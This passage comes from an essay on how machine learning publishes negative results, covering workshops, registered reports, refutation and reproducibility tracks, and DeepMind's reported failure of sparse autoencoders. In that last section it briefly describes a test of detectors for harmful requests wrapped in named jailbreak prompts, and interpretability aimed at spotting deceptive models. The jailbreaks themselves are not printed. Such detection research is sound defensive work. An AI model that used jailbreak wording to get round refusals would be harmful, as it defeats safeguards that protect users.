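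The papers seem to have moved in the same direction as the calls. At least four of the seven in the 2022 proceedings report that something the authors had built fell short. Most of the ten papers in PMLR's 2023 volume, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, are about the behavior of existing models, judging by titles such as "Are large language models good annotators?" Titles are a crude guide, though. "Pre-trained Language Models Do Not Help Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation", also in the 2023 volume, could easily describe the failure of something its authors had hoped would work.

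The organizers explained the change on ICBINB's 2026 home page. They argued that academic researchers who discover a limitation of a language model often lack the computing power to fix it, and that a paper which only describes a limitation, or a failed attempt to remove it, is hard to publish. Kostikova and colleagues counted many papers that describe limitations, so the claim that these are hard to publish is doubtful. Published reports of failures of researchers' own methods are still much rarer, as far as anyone has counted, and the workshop series now makes less room for them than it did.

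The rule about explaining the failure probably keeps out even more. Most abandoned projects are ambiguous failures. In 2020 a researcher could have submitted a full paper on one by arguing that it was interesting. Now they would have to diagnose the failure first or describe it in two pages.

The newer theme has an advantage for alignment researchers, because the 2026 organizers asked for papers on topics including failed safety tuning, weak resistance to adversarial attack, and models drifting from their goals after deployment. A researcher who found that a published method for making a model safer didn't work could submit that result to a workshop at a major conference.

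### Other venues for negative results

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is a similar series in natural language processing. Its organizers complain that the field's near-universal focus on benchmark scores leaves people with no way to learn what others have already tried. They ask for reports of failed techniques that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, preferably with some explanation of the failure. They also want reports of trivial baselines that work suspiciously well and of published results that change with the random initialization.

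The series has been smaller than one might expect from its purpose. In 2025 the organizers received 25 submissions and accepted 16 (64%), according to the preface to the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2025). The ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field's papers, lists 118 items for the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* from the six editions between 2020 and 2025. That figure seems to include a preface for each edition, which would leave about 112 papers. The largest edition was in 2022 and the smallest in 2023, with no clear trend.

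One of the 2025 talks, by Mondal and colleagues, was titled "Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer". Other researchers had identified neurons in language models that respond mainly to one language, so it was natural to hope that adjusting them would help a model carry skills from one language to another. A title that states the result, as this one does, saves time even for readers who don't open the paper.

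The organizers scheduled the seventh edition for late October 2026 in Budapest, alongside EMNLP. They planned to ask contributors with accepted papers to name the work that originally reported the positive result, and then to arrange joint discussions. This is a good idea, because the people who got a method to work are best placed to notice that someone else has set it up wrongly, but it can only help with methods that somebody has already published.

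Natural language processing also had an earlier outlet, the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results*, which is now dormant. A workshop may be easier to keep going than such a journal because it has a deadline, is attached to a conference, and needs only a couple of dozen papers a year.

Another workshop, the Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning, which met at NeurIPS in 2024 and ICLR in 2026, held a competition called the *Debunking Challenge*. Authors competed for a prize by disputing a theory, assumption or piece of folk knowledge that deep learning researchers commonly believe. To enter, they added one page to an ordinary submission explaining which belief they disputed, and they could leave that page out of the public version. Entering takes little extra work, and the format presents a result that might look disappointing as a claim about something people care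 about. But it suits widely shared beliefs, not negative results about a new method that few researchers have formed beliefs about.

Some years earlier, Mutharaju and Kapanipathi had considered how to judge such papers in *Are We Really Standing on the Shoulders of Giants?*, a position paper for a 2015 workshop on negative results in research on the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by machines. They feared that conferences which welcomed failures would be flooded with them, since research has more dead ends than successes. Their first criterion for quality was how obvious the failed idea was, because other people will try an obvious idea. They would also have given credit for the effort spent on a failure, which seems less sound, because a large effort may only show that the team took too long to stop.

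The workshops have not led to a large increase in published negative results. The idea did spread to neuroscience, where Savin and Williams borrowed the name "I can't believe it's not better!" for a 2024 workshop at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference.

### The paper written by an AI system

In 2025 Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, submitted three AI-generated papers to ICBINB as an experiment, with permission from the ICLR leadership and the workshop's organizers. The papers came from the company's AI Scientist-v2, a system based on language models that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code to test it, and writes the paper. ICBINB (2025) told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them ask not to review any of the three.

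Two of the three papers did not meet the bar for acceptance. Reviewers scored the other 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana AI later wrote that this was higher than the scores of 55% of the human-authored papers. The paper reported a negative result for the system's own idea, a new form of regularization (an extra constraint during training) meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways.

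Sakana AI was fairly candid about the limits of its result in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The company had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper, so the organizers never made the final check at which they could have rejected it. Its own staff reviewed all three papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main ICLR conference. They also found embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited the long short-term memory network to Goodfellow (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997).

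Sakana AI estimates that workshops like this one accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. At the workshop rate, three ordinary submissions would get about two acceptances on average, and one or none 22–35% of the time. The AI system had one of its three papers accepted, which is slightly worse than typical for the workshop, though three papers are far too few to be sure.

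People at Sakana AI also hand-picked the three papers for the negative-results workshop, submitting the generated papers they considered best while allowing for some variety. The announcement does not give the number they chose from, so readers know of one success but not how many attempts it took.

Some critics thought that a workshop for negative results was too easy a test. Sakana AI replied that negative results are valuable and that it had picked this workshop for its breadth of topics. Both points can be true. Reviewers at such a workshop don't require a method to outperform its baselines, which is the requirement that an automated researcher with mediocre ideas would find hardest to meet. It can still be unclear whether the idea or the code failed, and this is especially hard to settle when a program wrote the code. Sakana AI checked the code and had the system repeat its selected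 experiments several times. These steps make the result more likely to be reproducible, but a badly implemented method will also fail consistently when the experiment is repeated.

The system ran on language models from early 2025, so its performance is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. The more lasting consequence is that writing up a failure may take much less effort. If a program can turn a failed experiment into a readable paper overnight, researchers can no longer say they left it unwritten because other projects came first. Reviewers would then face the flood that Mutharaju and Kapanipathi feared, and would also have to decide which of the failures were real.

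### Did the workshops change anything?

These workshops have published few papers. The five ICBINB proceedings volumes contain 61, and the NLP series brings the total to about 170 over six years. ICLR alone received more than a hundred times that many submissions in 2026.

The number of submissions is more informative than the number of papers. In 2025, ICBINB received 40 submissions, excluding the three by the AI system, and the NLP workshop received 25. Both workshops told reviewers to welcome failure, limited papers to about four pages and gave them a good chance of acceptance. A large stock of finished negative papers would probably have produced far more submissions. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that researchers never write up most null results.

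Other explanations are possible. A workshop paper counts for little in a job application, yet the rule about explaining the failure adds weeks of work, and ICBINB's 2025 and 2026 editions required someone to travel to Singapore or Rio de Janeiro. These explanations also attribute the obstacle to authors and their incentives rather than to hostile reviewers.

Some of the workshop papers would have been published anyway. "Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" and "Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited", both on the 2020 list, also appeared at the main ICLR conference, in 2021 and 2022 respectively. Papers like these could get early comments at the workshop. It did more for a paper like Saul and colleagues', which reports a tie with an old method and would have been hard to publish elsewhere.

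The series has also depended on a fairly small group of people. Four of the nine editors of the 2022 volume had published in the previous one, PMLR's *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, and one researcher, Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem, is a co-author in four of the five volumes, including PMLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* from 2025. A regular community can make it less embarrassing to report failures, which was part of the founders' aim. But the overlap also suggests that the habit has not spread very far beyond the people who already approved of it. The latest edition, ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026), has 36 papers, mostly by new authors, so the series is at least not shrinking.

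Mutharaju and Kapanipathi suggested using citations to judge the long-term usefulness of negative papers, reasoning that a citation means somebody learned from the failure. Nobody has published such a count for these workshops. A count would also miss the most valuable effect, because a person who drops a plan after reading about a failure writes no paper in which to cite it.

It is hard to find a change at the main conferences that could be credited to the workshops. *Reproducibility*, the 2025 paper on AI governance, describes negative results in AI as still seldom published. It praises the debunking challenge as a notable step, but it regards preregistration workshops and the yearly reproducibility challenge as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences. The workshops for negative results are no bigger than these initiatives.

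The same paper recommends more funding for such workshops, to encourage people to write up their failures. The existing workshops receive so few papers that adding more would probably just divide the same submissions among them. Money might do more if it paid for the few weeks of extra experiments, which authors skip, needed to explain why a method doesn't work.

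## Review before results, refutation tracks and mandatory limitations sections

Workshops for negative results ask researchers to write up a failure after it has happened, when they have little reason to spend more weeks on it. In a registered report, a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows how it came out. Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explained the procedure in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence:

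1. The researchers write the first part of a paper, setting out the background, the research question, the hypotheses, and how they will collect and analyze the data.
2. Reviewers judge the plan and suggest changes, and the journal accepts or rejects it.
3. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the finished paper whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers run the experiment and add the results, and the reviewers check that they did what they said they would.

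Preregistration is a lighter procedure in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan in a repository. Nobody reviews the plan, and no journal commits to publishing the results. Readers can compare the paper with the plan, which helps against outcome reporting bias, but researchers can still leave the whole study unpublished.

The promise affects authors as well as reviewers, because authors know that a null result will appear in print. The main reason the TESS researchers gave for abandoning their null results was that they believed nobody would publish them.

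### The evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives from flexible analysis, or both.

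As a rough calculation, if both groups came from the same pool of studies, 44% of them positive, and researchers published every positive result, they would have to publish only about 3% of the negative ones to get a literature that is 96% positive. In Nissen and colleagues' model, even a field with careful experiments needs to publish more than about 9% of its negative results. The real share is probably above 3%, because researchers in the standard literature can also turn a negative result into a positive one by changing the analysis.

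The two groups of papers may have differed for reasons other than bias, though. A psychologist who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to choose a registered report, since a null result would be the interesting outcome. Someone who expects a positive result has less need of guaranteed publication. Registered reports would then have fewer positive results even if nobody were biased, and Scheel and colleagues could not prevent this by assigning researchers to a format at random.

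This probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. To explain all of it, about 55% of registered reports would have to test hypotheses that were bound to fail, assuming the rest succeeded as often as standard papers do. The 96% figure is also suspicious by itself. If studies had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect, psychologists would get about 80% positive results even if every hypothesis they tested were true.

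The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. In 2019 Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% positive results in preregistered psychology papers, some of which were registered reports, compared with 79% in other papers.

### Trials at computer vision and machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers first tried registered reports on a small scale at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2019, and then at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. They called the format pre-registration, but reviewers accepted papers before the experiments were run. *The pre-registration experiment*, the description of the 2020 NeurIPS workshop, gives the familiar motive of sparing researchers from repeating each other's unpublished failures.

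According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the website of the 2021 edition, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages in September, without confirmatory experiments. They heard the decision in October, presented the proposal in December and had until May to submit the results. In a second review, reviewers checked only that the authors had made a good-faith attempt at the experiments they had described.

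The proceedings therefore contain finished studies, each combining a proposal with its results. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* has 23 papers besides the preface. The share of these with negative outcomes would be machine learning's nearest equivalent to the 44% in psychology, but the outcomes are seldom clear from the titles. The 2021 workshop began with a summary of positive and negative results from earlier papers, but the abstract of that talk, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), gives no figures.

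Titles such as "Keypoints-aware Object Detection" and "SFTrack++" show that some authors proposed their own methods. If one of these methods failed, the paper would report a negative result for a new method, the kind that is scarcest elsewhere. The format also makes such a failure easier to interpret, because reviewers can insist beforehand on a fair amount of tuning and a strong baseline, so the authors can't later decide that the experiment was too weak to count.

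The series seems to have ended with the 2021 edition, whose proceedings came out in 2022. The organizers have not given a reason on the workshop's site. Interest may have fallen, since the 2021 workshop accepted only ten proposals, fewer than half the number of finished papers from the year before, although Albanie, Henriques and colleagues reported in *The pre-registration workshop* that they had received several requests to repeat the 2020 event. The format may also have deterred people, because organizers had to find reviewers for two rounds and authors had to present an untested idea publicly months before they could publish the result.

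### Why AI journals don't offer registered reports

Gundersen checked the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. At the time, the Center for Open Science listed more than 250 journals that did, and none of them specialized in AI. Gundersen also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal that accepts registered reports, and found none on AI.

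Gundersen favors registered reports but sees five limits on their use. Theoretical research has no experiment to register. Exploratory research has no hypothesis to test yet. The extra round of review takes time, which matters to researchers who fear that a competitor will publish the same idea first. Conferences usually have one deadline and one round of review, so authors whose plan was accepted but who missed the final deadline would leave behind a description of an experiment without results. Finally, annual conferences exist to spread results quickly, so Gundersen thinks registered reports belong in journals.

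The limit on theory excludes little, since by Gundersen's own count 81% of research at the top AI conferences is experimental. The limits that concern conferences matter less now that the journal TMLR reviews papers all year and could handle two rounds of review. The limit on exploratory work is much more serious, because researchers would not send a plan to reviewers before trying an idea informally, and they probably drop most ideas at that stage. Registered reports would suit the later stage, when a team has a promising method and wants to test whether it beats the alternatives.

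### Preregistration without reviewers

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) introduces a preregistration form that doesn't depend on reviewers. Researchers fill in the first half before training anything, stating what they want to predict, which data they will use, how they will measure success and which baselines they will compare against. They fill in the second half after choosing a final model but before testing it, describing the model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already looked at the test data.

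The first half matters because the same research question can lead to very different experiments. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how many people will re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few messages get that many. A model that predicts the actual number explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish the first as a success and discard the second.

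Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey with 12 possible measures of depression. Several found it hard to commit to a plan and wanted to list two options. Hofman and colleagues think that, without the form, several would have tried two versions of the problem and kept whichever worked better. During training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers, but kept the original choice because of the form.

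Afterwards they asked the students what they would do if the model did worse on the test data than expected. Half said they would stick to the plan. The other half described changing the model and testing it again, which makes the final score too optimistic unless the researcher reports every test. These students had just been told the purpose of the form, so the habit is evidently strong. All but one saw benefits in preregistration, though every student named an obstacle, such as the time it takes or how easily someone could quietly ignore the plan.

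This is a small study of volunteers from one university working on an assigned problem, so it is better evidence of how people misunderstand the form than of how much the form would improve published results. Hofman and colleagues also acknowledge that many preregistered studies might go unpublished. A public register would still supply the missing list of studies started. However, two of the registers that psychologists use let researchers keep a plan private, and a list with such gaps would give only a minimum count of those studies.

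### A conference track for refutations

These procedures all apply to new studies. Conferences often have no official way to correct a claim they have already published that turns out to be wrong. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction to it.

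Critics then have several poor options. One researcher found that the inventors of a new optimizer (an algorithm for training neural networks) had shown it beating a standard one that they had tuned badly. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, the researcher thought nobody would value a paper about this and documented the problem only on Twitter. Others publish in less prominent places. The online journal *Distill* ran a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network), and the critique has 2% as many citations as the original.

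The proposed track would run at conferences such as NeurIPS alongside the main program. Reviewers would ask whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and aimed at a central claim, and how influential the criticized work was. The conference would link each critique to the original paper, whose authors would take part in the review. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues want a separate track because main-track reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism, and sometimes have ties to it. They cite as precedent the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created after judging that researchers had too little incentive to publish such work.

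As an example of a suitable submission, they offered a critique of a paper on min-p, a way of choosing the next word when a language model writes text. Min-p discards every candidate whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely candidate's. The paper by Nguyen and colleagues that introduced it claimed better quality and more variety than standard methods, and it was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined its four lines of evidence:

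| Evidence for min-p | What the reexamination found |
| --- | --- |
| People's ratings of the text | The paper omitted the scores for one of two baselines, a third of all the scores collected |
| Scores on benchmarks | On math problems, min-p was about level with the other methods when each got the same amount of tuning |
| Ratings by a language model | Min-p received about twice as much tuning as one baseline and ten times as much as another |
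| Use by other programmers | Nguyen and colleagues could not substantiate the figures and removed them |

To correct for the number of attempts in the benchmark test, Schaeffer and colleagues ran each method at many settings, randomly drew an equal number of settings for each, and compared the best scores. This took about 6,000 hours on high-end GPUs for a single benchmark. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompts were in the wrong format for most of the models, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment, and this time min-p was ahead for 2 of 12 models.

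The human ratings are more ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests comparing min-p with both baselines on quality and variety at three levels of randomness. Min-p was significantly better in five, or in one after a strict correction for multiple tests. This contradicts the original claim that min-p scored higher "across all settings". But chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average, so min-p probably does help in some settings. In a second set of ratings, min-p did best in conditions where every method scored relatively badly, and people could avoid those conditions. The critique shows that the published evidence was inadequate, but it doesn't show that min-p has no advantage anywhere.

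Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues answer three objections to the track. The first is that it is unnecessary because the main conferences already publish important critiques. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get through review. The second is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope the criteria would discourage. The third is that a refutation can itself be wrong. For example, critics of one defense against adversarial examples first reported that it failed, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Replies from the original authors would help here, as Nguyen and colleagues' correction about the prompts did.

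The proposal also doesn't address a selection effect in its own criteria, which reward critiques that change what people believe. If a researcher rechecked five celebrated papers and found that four were sound, only the fifth would make a strong submission. Readers of the track would see one refutation and none of the four confirmations, and could conclude that the field's best-known work is less reliable than it is. The criteria would also exclude nearly all negative results on new methods, since a method that nobody has heard of has had no influence.

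### The reproducibility challenge at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS accepted the proposal for its 2025 position paper track and discussed it in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. In 2026 it created an official track for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which partly overlaps with the proposal and avoids the problem of one-sided results. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 by inviting people to pick a published paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organizers promise to value failed reproductions as highly as confirmations.

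The official track is a modest change. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. Authors first had to get their paper accepted by TMLR by September 30, and a committee then checked that it fitted the track. The papers remain TMLR papers and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors gain a chance to present their work alongside the main program in Sydney, where the conference runs from December 6 to 13, 2026. This may persuade more people to attempt reproductions, but the hardest step, getting the paper through review, is the same as before.

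The track also covers only claims published since 2025, so it too leaves out researchers' own failed ideas.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, have made reproducing papers much less work. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv organized an attempt to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

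A paper counts toward the 23% if even one of its roughly 16 extracted claims was disputed, so the figure is not the share of ICML papers that are wrong. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, which suggests that an agent's failure is often due to the attempt rather than the paper. Missing code and data also caused difficulties, as did tests at a smaller scale than the original. But unusually, the organizers know how many papers people tried to reproduce, so they can report the confirmations, failures and disagreements together.

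### What authors admit in limitations sections

Conferences can also ask researchers to disclose what went badly in successful papers. Two of the main natural language processing conferences require a limitations section, EMNLP since 2022 and ACL since 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., September 2026) analyzed 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025, using a language model to sort their contents into categories.

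Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before conferences required one. At the first conference to require one, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. But the sections are short, with a median of about 140 words in 2025, and few report that anything performed badly. Thaeprasit and colleagues found a limitation they call empirical underperformance in 7.5% of full-length ACL papers and 12.2% of short ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both percentages are approximate because a language model classified the limitations, and the researchers checked it against human readers before they added underperformance to the list of categories.

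The most common admission is about scope, for instance that the authors tested only small models or only English. About 30% of the sections contained one in 2020 and more than 65% did in 2025. Such an admission covers what the authors didn't test, whereas a negative result is about something they tested that didn't work. Admissions about scope are useful to anyone who wants to apply the method elsewhere, and they are easy to make because they cast no doubt on the reported success.

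Authors also tend to soften what they disclose. A statement about strong results came immediately before 23% of admissions of underperformance, compared with 9% if the order of statements were random. In 90 papers from 2025, the limitations section contained no actual limitation. Some of these described only plans to extend the method to other cases, without disclosing that those cases were untested. Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that they inferred these patterns from the order of statements and can't tell whether authors meant to soften anything.

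A limitations section is therefore a poor substitute for a negative result. It can appear only in a paper that a conference has accepted, so it can't cover studies in the file drawer. It could do more about the failures that go unreported when a project succeeds if conferences required authors to state how many versions of the method they tried and which baselines beat it on any dataset. Authors would probably comply, as they did with the existing rule, but reviewers couldn't verify their answers. Preregistration has the same weakness, and one of the students whom Hofman and colleagues interviewed suggested addressing it with automatic, time-stamped logs of data preparation and training.

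## Sparse autoencoders: a publicly reported failure

Research groups rarely announce that an agenda they helped build is not working as well as hoped, even though they often write limitations sections about work they consider successful. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, made such an announcement about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then one of the most popular methods in its field.

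### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list layer by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a model represents many more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the few concepts relevant to the current text.

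An SAE is a separate network that tries to undo this sum. Its first part, the encoder, turns the activation x into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry in z is the strength of one feature. The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

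Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their SAEs 32 features for every number in the activation, which came to 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on activations from 500 million word fragments. The training procedure adjusts the SAE to minimize

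‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it pushes most features to zero.

A toy example shows what the second term does. Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favors the single feature. The penalty also shrinks that feature's strength slightly, because the total loss is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5. Newer variants such as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold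 for each feature.

An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means. Researchers usually have a language model write a short description, such as "Arabic text", based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. They can also steer the model the SAE was trained on by raising a feature's strength while the model generates text. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

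Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, has described the early hopes for SAEs as very ambitious. Researchers hoped SAEs would find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally account for everything in the activation. The resulting list of concepts would be valuable for alignment because researchers could search it for signs of deception or hidden goals. In a progress update from this period, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic science. It later released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

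Nobody knows a model's true concepts, so no one could check whether the list was right. Researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features and by how easily people could describe the features.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), the DeepMind team, reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already help with something. They chose the task of detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful, even if the request comes with a jailbreak, which is wording that tricks a chatbot into answering requests it should refuse. They trained detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them with others:

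| | Training | Test on unfamiliar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look harmful, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Two role-play prompts, a prompt known as AIM, and a string of characters found by automated search | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Twists that make a harmful text harmless | Asking how many words it has; telling the model to ignore it | Asking for it in capitals; asking for synonyms of its key words |
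| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The baseline was a linear probe. To train one, researchers collect activations from prompts they have labeled as harmful or harmless. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Training sets the weights so that harmful prompts get high probabilities. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are the strengths of SAE features, usually only a few.

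An SAE can only lose information when it rebuilds an activation, so the team did not expect SAE probes to beat linear probes on familiar prompts, but they hoped for an advantage on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe uses every number in the activation and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features might have to rely on the relevant concepts.

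They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe used activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues found that probes with a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. They also trained a linear probe on the activation as rebuilt by the SAE, with no limit on the number of features. It scored about 0.05 below the probe on the original activation on unfamiliar prompts, compared with less than 0.003 below it on familiar ones. On the unfamiliar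 prompts, it ranked roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe.

The Gemma Scope SAEs had learned from ordinary text, not from real conversations with the chatbot, so the team then trained new SAEs on conversations and also adapted the old ones. This closed only about half of the gap. Several further variations made no significant difference. Because the team put most of the extra effort into the SAEs and not the baseline, careless implementation is a less likely explanation for this failure than for most failed experiments.

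SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Among the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have succeeded by using punctuation. The team removed this and similar cues from the data. That also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise presumably have relied on the same cues, so the final comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

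Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAE probes underperformed, but they suspected a mixture of two causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. Or the concepts may be there, but current SAEs represent them badly or miss them. The first explanation counts against the idea and the second against the implementation, so the result belongs in Lee's ambiguous class.

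They decided to deprioritize fundamental research on SAEs and turn to work such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and guessed that it had invested too much in them. They kept SAEs as a tool, however, and did not advise everyone to stop working on them.

The team did not consider the material "a good fit for turning into a paper" and posted it on LessWrong instead. The post collects loosely related notes, some about technical changes to SAE training, and a conference reviewer might well have asked for a clearer story. Without the forum, some of the material would probably have gone unpublished. The team had done much to promote SAEs, so this is a rare case of researchers publishing a negative result about their own agenda.

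### Tests on 113 datasets

One task might have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page and whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs made by a different group.

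The baselines were five kinds of classifier applied directly to the activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each was tuned over 10 settings. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. For each task, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set of methods and repeated the procedure. They called this method the "quiver of arrows". It keeps SAE probes from getting credit for wins that could be identified only from the test data.

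They expected SAE probes to lose when data were plentiful, so they also looked for harder conditions in which it might help to start from meaningful features:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plentiful, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
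| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Changed test data | Eight tasks, some with translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression directly.

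One feature seemed to detect the phrase "living room" and scored 0.99 on English text. On the same text translated into French, it scored 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" fit the examples people had looked at, but the feature was specific to English.

### Early gains that disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels had published a more favorable account a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they explain how their results became "substantially more negative". They repeatedly found an advantage for SAEs that shrank when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

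The first apparent advantage, on tasks with many wrong labels, came from comparing the highest test scores of each type of probe. When the researchers chose methods by validation score instead, they could no longer predict which would win, so the earlier successes were probably luck.

The second was in finding flaws in datasets. In a collection of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, one SAE feature separated the two groups with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a period, and the human-written ones with a space. Nanda, their senior co-author, suggested running an ordinary probe over a large body of text to see which words it responded to most strongly, and it also responded to punctuation. Until then, it had looked as though only an SAE could make this discovery.

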